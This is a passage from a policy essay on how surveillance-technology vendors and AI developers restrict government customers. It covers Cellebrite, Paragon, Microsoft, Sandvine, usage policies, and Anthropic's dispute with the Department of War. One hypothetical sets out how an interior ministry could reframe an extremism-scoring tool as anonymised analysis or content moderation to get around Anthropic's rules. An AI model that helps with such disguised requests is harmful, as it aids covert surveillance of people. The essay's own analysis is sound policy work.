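Such an assessment can show that a procedure exists and that staff use it, but it is weaker evidence about results. Secrecy laws may prevent the company from showing the assessor its most sensitive orders, and where the state has direct access to the network, there are no orders to sample. In the 2018–19 round the board found that all eleven companies it considered, including Nokia, Telia and Telenor, were making good-faith efforts. This was probably a fair judgement of Telenor, since the contact point also found much to praise in its conduct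 before the coup. But Telenor had no exit plan, and despite its careful manual for handling requests, it refused none once soldiers were making them.

### Whether to stay or leave

The argument for staying is that a reluctant operator can still refuse some demands and keep people connected. Telenor did both. It resisted real-time interception for almost fourteen months after the coup, and its network let people use encrypted services such as Signal. When the regime blocked mobile internet, Telenor offered subsidised calls and text messages instead.

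But Telenor's influence was narrow. It had no remaining influence over historical data, and it handed over more each month it stayed. Its refusal to activate interception was also fragile, because the company has conceded that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the regime had threatened its employees. By the middle of 2021, Telenor could hardly have stayed on the old terms, because the regime had set a deadline for activation and meeting it would have breached sanctions.

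Leaving ends a company's part in the abuse but may make things worse for its customers. Access Now's *It's Not Over Until It's Over*, published shortly before the handover, put Telenor's market share at nearly 30% and the combined share of two military-owned operators at about 55%. The sale therefore left roughly 85% of the market with companies that the military owned or had close ties to.

Telenor argues that the sale did not change the risk to customers' privacy, because any owner would have had to obey the same orders. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that refusing interception protected people, since any such protection ended when Telenor left. A stronger version of its argument is that the protection was about to end anyway, which on the evidence is probably true.

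The company had more choice about how it left, and especially about what it did before the coup. The contact point suggests that it could have looked for ways to store less data, taught customers about the risks and worked with other companies to build leverage over the military. Telenor points out in *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data* that its licence required it to keep data, so it could not have done all of this freely. But it could have made an exit plan while Myanmar still had a civilian government. It could also have declined to install interception equipment that it was determined never to use, though it might have lost its licence as a result.

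### When equipment works without its vendor

The interception system in Myanmar depended on software updates that sanctions prohibited. A vendor can deliberately exploit such dependence by withholding updates and repairs, as the network-equipment maker Sandvine did when it withdrew from authoritarian markets. This works only until the customer finds another supplier or learns to manage without one. By 2024, a study that Telenor had funded as part of the mediation was advising people in Myanmar to assume interception was active on all four mobile networks.

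A customer that needs nothing more from the vendor has little reason to obey its rules. This is true of a monitoring centre in Tehran, and would be true of an AI model hosted inside a customer's country if the developer could no longer switch it off. The contract may still forbid spying on dissidents, but the vendor then depends on the government's goodwill to comply.

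## Suspending a government customer, and what makes vendors do it

A vendor that learns of abuse after a sale can try to withdraw the product. The process starts with an allegation, usually from a victim, a journalist or a researcher. Someone then has to find evidence that the product was involved and which agency used it. That evidence may be on the victim's phone, in the agency's logs or in the vendor's business records, but the vendor can often reach only its own records without help. The vendor then decides whether to suspend the agency, often after hearing the agency's side.

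The effect of a suspension depends on the vendor's technical control over the product. A vendor that runs the service on its own servers can switch it off. If the product is on the customer's premises, the vendor may be able to revoke a licence or disable the product remotely. Otherwise it can only withhold updates and refuse further sales, while the customer keeps using what it already has. The vendor therefore needs to check that the customer has stopped.

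### Cellebrite in Russia, Serbia, Jordan and Kenya

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces a tool called UFED, which copies a phone's contents, sometimes without the passcode. In March 2021 it announced that it would "immediately" stop selling to Russian government customers. Three months later, a Russian investigative unit used UFED on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition politician in custody, according to SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident’s phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026). The Citizen Lab published the forensic evidence only in June 2026.

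Cellebrite says that after March 2021 it could stop devices from working or receiving updates, but it is unclear why the one allegedly used on an activist's phone still worked. *Russia allegedly used a forensics platform to hack an activist's phone* (Tate, 2026) reports the company's reply that the hardware was old and that Russia used it without consent. This is a weak defence, because a cutoff only matters when the customer wants to keep using the product.

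In Serbia, Cellebrite went further than ending sales. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used UFED outside legal procedures on the phones of activists and journalists. In some cases, unlocking the phone let officers plant spyware on it. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite said it had investigated each claim and would stop "the use of our products by the relevant customers at this time", according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). It did not name the customers, and the phrase "at this time" left room to reinstate them.

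The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) states that Cellebrite has access to its technology in use in Serbia. If so, the company might have found the misuse itself, but it says it began looking after Amnesty published its findings. The suspension probably made it harder to plant spyware for officers who had relied on UFED to get into phones. Phone hacking in Serbia continued, as the 2026 Pegasus case shows.

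Cellebrite responded differently to the next two allegations. In January 2026, *Jordan* (Al-Shawareb, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) described the use of its tools against Jordanian civil society. The authorities had seized the activists' phones during arrests and interrogations between late 2023 and mid-2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). A month later, the Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reported traces of Cellebrite's tools on the Samsung phone of Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan activist who plans to run for president in 2027. Police had taken the phone when they arrested him in July 2025.

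Cellebrite dismissed both sets of allegations and did not commit to investigating them, according to TechCrunch's *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*. The quality of the evidence does not obviously explain the change in Cellebrite's response, since in all three countries technicians found traces on phones that the authorities had held. Before publishing its Kenyan findings, the Citizen Lab (2026) wrote to Cellebrite to ask how it would compensate for any harm it had contributed to there and whether it would consider watermarking. A watermark left on each phone could identify the customer whose device had opened it, so that an agency could not easily deny responsibility.

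### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, another Israeli company, makes Graphite, spyware that can infect a phone without its owner noticing. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with it. Seven were in Italy, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. The seven included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea.

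Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2025), in *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy*, reported on 6 February, about a week after the warnings became public, that Paragon had ended its contract. An Italian parliamentary committee later said the contract was first suspended and then terminated. Paragon says it terminated the contract because the government and parliament did not take up its offer of a way to find out whether its system had been used against Cancellato. The government says both sides agreed to end the contract. Officials quoted in TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal* said that giving Paragon access to the logs would have exposed sensitive data.

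In June 2025 the committee acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against two of the rescue activists, according to the Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*. The committee found no evidence that Italy's two intelligence agencies had targeted Cancellato. Prosecutors have since confirmed that someone targeted him with Paragon's spyware, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, but this alone does not establish who did.

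Paragon therefore gave up a government customer without proving that the customer had hacked the editor. By its own account, the customer's refusal to allow a log check was reason enough. Dropping customers who refuse such checks is a useful rule for any vendor that cannot inspect a customer's system on its own, because an agency then cannot keep its access by withholding the evidence. NSO has a similar rule on paper. An innocent agency may also refuse a check to protect its real investigations, so a vendor with this rule has to accept losing some legitimate customers.

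### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a technical advantage over Cellebrite and Paragon, because the service it withdrew ran in its own data centres. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the system stored recordings of millions of calls a day, and that intelligence sources said officers had used them to prepare airstrikes.

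Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. Microsoft (2025) announced this review on 15 August and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

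Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company and the lawyers had examined financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not open the military's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records they examined supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft disabled some of those services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft said it could not access.

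By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the Guardian reported that the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes and left the Netherlands within days of the exposé. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. CBS News notes that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this. Microsoft's suspension may have deprived the unit of some useful tools and put it to the trouble of moving, but the unit apparently kept the recordings.

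An immediate freeze might have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have had to act against a military customer based on a newspaper article, before checking its own records. Microsoft says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Giving a customer that chance is fair, but it also gives the customer time to copy files.

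The suspension was also partial. Access Now complained that Microsoft had not said which services it had stopped, and alleged that the company had helped move the data to Israel. The defence ministry is still a customer. The Decoder reports that it wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, after its technology units moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both had agreed to build data centres in Israel under Nimbus, a government programme meant to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

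Microsoft's own employees might have reported the problem sooner. Unit 8200 reportedly had a customised, separate area within Azure, though Microsoft says its chief executive was not told what data the unit planned to store there. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports concern at the company that other military units had also broken its terms. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, after an investigation into whether the local office had been open with headquarters. Microsoft has since promised closer reviews before it signs national security contracts and has given staff an anonymous way to report suspected misuse.

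### Sandvine's withdrawal

Sandvine, a company founded in Canada, sells equipment that inspects internet traffic as it crosses an operator's network. Operators use it to manage congestion, but governments can use it to block websites or divert a target's browser to a site that installs spyware. The Citizen Lab reported in March 2018 that somebody was using Sandvine devices to block political and human rights websites in Egypt and Turkey. Sandvine disputed the findings. In 2020 it cancelled a deal in Belarus after journalists reported that its equipment had helped the government block websites during protests over a presidential election.

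Sandvine made the larger withdrawal, after a US penalty. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, citing mass web monitoring and censorship in Egypt. US suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with American goods, software or technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one. That September, Sandvine said it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, to sell only in democracies. The department removed Sandvine from the list in October.

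At least one government has replaced a vendor that left. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan had built its national internet filter with Sandvine's technology in 2018. After Sandvine left the country in 2023, the authorities installed a new system based on technology from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company.

| Vendor and customer | Who exposed the misuse | Time until the vendor acted | What the vendor cut off | Replacement |
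|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Amnesty International | About ten weeks | Use of its products by unnamed agencies | Not publicly known |
| Paragon, Italy | WhatsApp | About a week | Graphite | Not publicly known |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | The Guardian | Seven weeks | Some storage and AI services | Data moved, reportedly with Amazon as the planned host |
| Sandvine, Egypt and others | The Citizen Lab, journalists | Over six years, but seven months after the US listing | Business in 56 countries, in stages | Pakistan turned to a Chinese supplier |

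Outsiders found the abuse in all four cases. This may be partly because a vendor that catches a customer itself can end the contract without the case becoming public. But NSO has also learned of abuse mostly from outsiders. Publicity also seems to have affected how quickly vendors acted. Paragon, which acted fastest, had marketed itself as a more responsible alternative to older spyware companies and had that reputation to protect.

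### What vendors can see

Like NSO, other spyware companies say they cannot see what their customers do. A leak from Intellexa, an NSO competitor, makes that claim harder for the industry to defend.

Intellexa sells Predator, spyware that normally infects a phone when its owner opens a malicious link. The customer keeps the stolen data on a server in its own country. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses a leaked training video from mid-2023, in which an instructor connects to one of these customer systems with TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program. The control panel lists at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle and Falcon. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor says it is a live customer environment.

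The instructor then spends half an hour going through the customer's logs. They record a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the target's internet address and the phone's software version. A window on the same remote computer shows a login page, with a username already filled in, for the dashboard that customers use to choose targets and read stolen data. Amnesty International concludes that Intellexa's staff had privileged access to the network holding that data. Nothing in the recording indicates that the customer had approved the connection.

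This shows that a vendor can retain access to a system on a government's premises, and the logs that Intellexa used for training could also have helped it investigate a complaint. Amnesty International acknowledges that the evidence does not prove Intellexa could enter every customer's system at all times. A login page also does not show that employees read victims' messages. When Haaretz asked about the access, a lawyer for the company's founder, Tal Dilian, replied only that Dilian had committed no crime and had not operated any cyber system.

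Vendors have reasons to know little about how their products are used, since knowledge can make them liable and government customers want their targets kept secret. A good objection to closer monitoring is that it could expose the victim's private messages to a foreign company as well as to the police. A log of when an agency used the product and against which phone would reveal much less, and the vendor could open it only after a credible complaint. Microsoft's review used even less information. Its business records did not show what was in the recordings, but they provided enough evidence to justify cutting off services.

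### What outside penalties have achieved

The Entity List has had its clearest effect on Sandvine, which changed its business to get off the list. Sandvine was probably unusually vulnerable, because ordinary telecom operators made up much of its market and could easily buy elsewhere. Spyware companies sell almost entirely to governments, some of which care little about an American blacklist.

NSO has been on the list since November 2021. The listing did not put the company out of business, but at the end of 2023 it had fewer customers, in fewer countries, than before the listing. The listing may have helped drive some away, but so may NSO's own screening, the Pegasus Project or tighter Israeli controls.

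In March 2023 President Biden also barred federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that posed security or human rights risks. The following year the State Department began denying visas to people involved in misusing such spyware, and the Treasury sanctioned Dilian and several Intellexa companies. Treasury sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they freeze the target's assets in the United States and bar Americans from most dealings with the target.

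The sanctions on Intellexa did not shut down its Predator spyware. In the summer of 2025, more than a year after the first sanctions, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link that Amnesty International attributes to Predator. Google has warned several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia that Predator's operators had probably targeted them. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) reports that Predator was also used to hack a prominent journalist there. Intellexa might have had more customers without the sanctions, but it could still offer the customers it had new ways to infect phones.

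The European Union relies on export licensing. Under rules that took their present form in 2021, companies need a licence to export listed products such as intrusion software. If a company knows that an unlisted surveillance product is intended for internal repression, it must tell its national authority, which can then require a licence. But each member state decides on its own exporters' applications, so a vendor may get its licence from a sympathetic government. In December 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar.

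WhatsApp instead sued NSO in October 2019, five months after NSO had used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, describes the rulings that followed. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, but in October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation. This left a judgment of $4,447,190, less than 3% of what the jury had awarded.

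The injunction that Hamilton issued at the same time could cost NSO much more. It permanently bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts and from developing or selling technology that interacts with the service, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. In May 2026, Access Now and ten other groups asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, to keep the injunction.

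The injunction has proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. Its evidence was a statement from one of its investigators, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO from technical patterns but did not disclose the details. Hamilton refused on 16 October because WhatsApp had not provided the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt requires. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

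In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, Smalley (2026) quotes Hamilton's view that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now objects that disclosure would teach spyware companies how to avoid detection. A court should not punish a company on evidence that nobody can test, but a platform that reveals its methods may catch fewer attackers. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 largely because of the same concern about disclosure.

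The Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain launched in February 2024, brings governments, companies and campaigners together to agree on responsible uses of commercial hacking tools. It relies on voluntary cooperation, and nobody can be fined for ignoring the code of practice that participating states produced in 2025. NSO sent comments to a public consultation and then presented its involvement as a sign of responsible conduct. British and French officials told The Record that they had not invited NSO and that submitting comments did not make a company a responsible actor. Some campaigners want abusive vendors excluded, while other participants hope that taking part will lead those vendors to reform.

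### New names, owners and buyers

Penalties weaken when a company can change its name or its owners. Intellexa has sold its Predator spyware as Helios, Nova, Green Arrow and Red Arrow, which makes it harder for an official or a bank to recognise. But Sandvine became AppLogic Networks in 2025, after the United States had already delisted it, so a new name is not always an evasion. American investors have bought Paragon and NSO, the latter while it was still on the Entity List. New owners can impose better controls, but they may also have the connections in Washington to get restrictions lifted.

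The US government has become less strict. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the company. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, signed a contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration paused it for review, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025. Deibert (2026), the founder of the Citizen Lab, warns in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* that such contracts give vendors an American seal of approval that helps them sell to authoritarian governments.

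European governments are large buyers too. Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026) found that European law enforcement widely uses Cellebrite's tools, with limited safeguards for people's rights. This business makes it easier for Cellebrite to give up a customer such as Serbia, but it also lets the company ignore complaints from Kenya without losing its main income. European governments could require remote disabling and a record of each suspension in their own contracts. As large customers, they would have more influence over Cellebrite than outside researchers do.

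## Writing usage rules that bind a government

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, it relied on a standard term that prohibits storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Without such a term, a vendor first has to argue with its customer about whether the conduct was wrong. The large AI developers now publish far more detailed rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI put new versions into effect in November 2026.

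### What the rules prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section on surveillance, censorship and police work that applies to every user. The equivalent rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) appear under several headings. Any customer with a national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose also needs OpenAI's approval.

| | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 |
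|---|---|---|
| Monitoring people | No tracking of a person's movements, online activities, communications or associations without consent, whether live or from stored data | No monitoring or profiling of private or sensitive information without the person's authorisation |
| Scoring people | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent | No classification of people by social behaviour or personal traits |
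| Police decisions | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence; no predictive policing | No predicting that someone will offend based solely on traits or profiling; no automated high-stakes action without human review |
| Censorship | No picking out content to censor for a government | No specific clause, but a general ban on interfering with people's exercise of human rights |
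| Building surveillance tools | No building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance | No specific clause |
| Exceptions for governments | Contracts tailored to the customer's public mission and legal authorities | Case-by-case exceptions, which may require written terms |

Anthropic's clause on tools covers using Claude to build them, so an agency that uses Claude only to write its surveillance software breaks the rules even if the finished system never calls a model. OpenAI could reasonably treat writing code for a banned purpose as a banned use, but its text leaves a customer more room to argue otherwise.

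Google's policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent and requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm individual rights. Google may make exceptions where it thinks substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Licences for open-weight models vary widely in the uses they restrict. Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, bans espionage and military use. It also bans collecting or inferring sensitive information about people unless the user has obtained the right to do so under applicable law, which an interior ministry can often arrange for itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use.

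### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's earlier rules on law enforcement listed exceptions for back-office tools and some analytical applications, which made it hard to tell what was allowed. The company simplified the wording in a revision that took effect in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the permitted uses did not change.

The 2026 revision also consists mostly of clarifications. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the new examples draw on misuse the company saw during the year, including surveillance. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a customer or legal department can now hold a product team to the policy's express wording. That wording will also make it harder for a police contractor to claim that sorting through old posts is not surveillance.

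OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in 2024. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had used the company's models before then through Microsoft's cloud service, which had different rules. OpenAI's ban therefore did little while a partner sold the same models on other terms.

The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence purposes. The 2026 version adds law enforcement, so police forces now need permission for work they could once have started from an ordinary account. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models also need approval. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

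### How a government gets an exception

A government can try to negotiate changes to the standard rules. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may tailor restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and other safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. The policy does not list the governments that qualify or the rules that can be negotiated.

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* gives more detail, listing what the company considers in a partner, including democratic governance, respect for human rights, meaningful oversight and the strength of the legal system. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, and admits that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In those cases it may consider strategic alignment, but should not decide on that basis alone. An autocracy could therefore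 qualify, but almost certainly only if it were friendly.

OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or official oversight for all partners. It expects its decisions to form a kind of case law, but unlike courts, it does not promise to publish them. It promises only to share its precedents inside the company and to announce any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders may never learn which ministry got an exception, just as they cannot learn which governments NSO turned down.

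### A ministry that ranks accounts by "extremism risk"

Suppose an interior ministry wants a tool that reads public social media posts, scores each account for "extremism risk" and sends the highest-scoring names to the police. The ministry has not negotiated special terms with anyone.

Anthropic's policy forbids this on several grounds. The tool monitors people's online activities without their consent and sends names to the police, which amounts to suggesting whom to investigate. The clause on building tools also bars the ministry from having Claude write the program and then running it with another model.

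The clause on scoring has a gap, because it covers only scoring done "without notification or their consent". The ministry could announce the programme in an official gazette and say that it had notified everyone. The clauses on tracking and police decisions would still apply, so the gap matters only for schemes that fall outside both.

The ministry might get more help by describing the project differently. Anthropic permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, so the ministry could ask for a map of extremist topics by district and match the posts to their writers later. Anthropic also permits content moderation, so a contractor could ask for help labelling "extremist" posts without mentioning that the ministry wants them removed. Both plans would still break the policy, because the exemptions do not cover work done for a prohibited purpose. But Anthropic would have to discover that purpose,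 which may not appear in the requests.

Two of the rules in OpenAI's policy also clearly apply. The ministry needs approval because its purpose is law enforcement, and the policy bans classifying people by their social behaviour, which is exactly what the tool does. The ban on predicting crime is easier to avoid because it covers only predictions based "solely" on personal traits or profiling. The ministry could add each person's arrest record to the formula. It could also argue that it is not predicting crime, because extremism is not a crime.

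If the ministry applied for an exception, it could also argue over OpenAI's definition of mass surveillance. The definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and a ministry with a decree can claim its monitoring is neither. It also covers retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights", which offers little protection to a blogger in a country where criticising the president is illegal. The ministry would have more trouble with the ban on inferring sensitive traits, such as religion, and using them to disadvantage people. OpenAI also requires a human in charge who exercises real judgement, so an officer who approves a thousand names in a morning should not be enough.

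Google's ban on monitoring people without consent covers the tool, unless the exception for public benefit applies. Whether Meta's licence permits the tool depends largely on what the ministry's own law allows. The ministry would break no usage rule by using DeepSeek's R1.

This project would therefore violate Anthropic's standard policy and probably OpenAI's. The ministry's realistic options are to hide its purpose, negotiate an exception or run a model whose licence does not prohibit the project.

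### Why "all lawful uses" restrains little

Some governments want a much simpler rule, an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the customer do anything with the model that the law permits. This excludes some conduct, and it may exclude a good deal where courts are independent and legislators can investigate the security services. The vendor also avoids making political judgements that it may be badly placed to make.

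A government customer may also write the law its use must comply with. The interior ministry could make its ranking tool lawful by drafting a decree on extremism, and its own lawyers would then decide, perhaps in secret, whether each use complied. Hacking Team's Ethiopian customer similarly relied on its government's terrorism label.

A government may restrict expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on such freedoms, only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Human rights bodies apply similar tests to surveillance. A decree would therefore satisfy only the first condition. The ministry would still have to explain why it must score people nobody suspects of anything, and why a warrant for particular suspects would not be enough.

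A human rights standard is harder for a vendor to apply and enforce than a specific ban, because reasonable lawyers disagree about proportionality and an intelligence agency will rarely share the facts needed to judge it. Broad wording can also forbid too much. For example, Anthropic bans any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs" people's liberty, which read literally would cover any tool that helps police arrest a murderer. A policy can instead use specific bans for familiar abuses and keep the human rights standard for cases its drafters did not foresee. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's principles both combine the two to some extent.

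### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The best-documented attempt by an AI developer to hold its terms against a powerful government took place in the United States. The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its rules for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

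Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

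The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in Clearinghouse's litigation database. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk.

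Under Secretary Emil Michael set out most of the government's reasons in an internal memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software at a critical moment. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding and said that it had no remote "kill switch".

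According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If that is true, the two sides were fighting over who sets the limits rather than a planned surveillance programme. The dispute therefore shows the consequences a developer can face for keeping its terms, but gives little evidence about whether those terms prevented any surveillance.

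### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts have treated them differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation made under a defence procurement law in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that the department had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after acting against it, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage.

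The other designation rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review it. On 25 September that court upheld the designation two to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. It also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy on AI safety.

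The majority reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. An AI developer can restrain a customer by training its model to refuse requests, but on this reading, that ability can also make the developer a security risk under the law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, such as sabotage, and not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, also criticises the uncertainty the decision creates for contractors.

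On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the second designation remained in force.

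### OpenAI's separate agreement

After the Department of War's talks with Anthropic failed, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three limits. The department may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and says it asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

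The first two limits closely resemble those the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government had rejected any restrictions at all. OpenAI's later principles suggest one possible explanation. They define mass surveillance largely as unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, much of which American law already forbids. A limit that mostly follows existing law constrains the department less than one that a company can interpret for itself. The personal hostility between the two sides may also have mattered.

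The department quickly found another supplier. Anthropic kept its models out of uses it objected to, but any protection for Americans now depends on OpenAI's wording and its willingness to enforce that wording against a customer that has already punished one vendor.

### Whether a company should overrule a government

Critics of Anthropic argue that elected officials, not executives, should decide how an army uses its tools. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot then be certain what the product will do.

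This worry is reasonable, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know in advance if it will refuse part of the work. But it is a better argument for clear terms before signing and notice before any change than for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had stated its two limits in the contract. The department could have bought another product for the excluded work, or stopped buying from Anthropic without also telling its contractors to avoid the company. A vendor that declines to supply something does not overrule the government, which keeps all its legal powers and most of its other suppliers.

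The democratic argument also weakens where the government does not answer to voters. OpenAI defers to governments only if they are "accountable to their publics" and act within the rule of law. The interior ministry of a closed autocracy has no better claim than a software company to speak for the people whose posts the ministry reads. A vendor that accepts this still has to decide which governments deserve deference.

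### Foreigners outside the "domestic" limits

OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance protects a government's own population and other people within its jurisdiction. The limit in Anthropic's contract protected only Americans. Neither would clearly stop an agency from monitoring millions of people in another country.

There are practical reasons for drawing the line between foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance. Nearly every state collects foreign intelligence, and a vendor that refused to support any of it would have few national security customers. Domestic surveillance is also a special danger to democracy, because a government can use it against the voters, journalists and judges who are supposed to keep that government under control.

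But a foreigner's privacy matters just as much, and foreigners usually have fewer defences. They cannot vote against the government that watches them, and they may have no standing in its courts. The gap is especially serious with authoritarian customers because their targets often live abroad. A dissident who has fled to Vancouver and become a Canadian citizen may fall outside OpenAI's definition, even though the security service watching her sees her as a domestic opponent.

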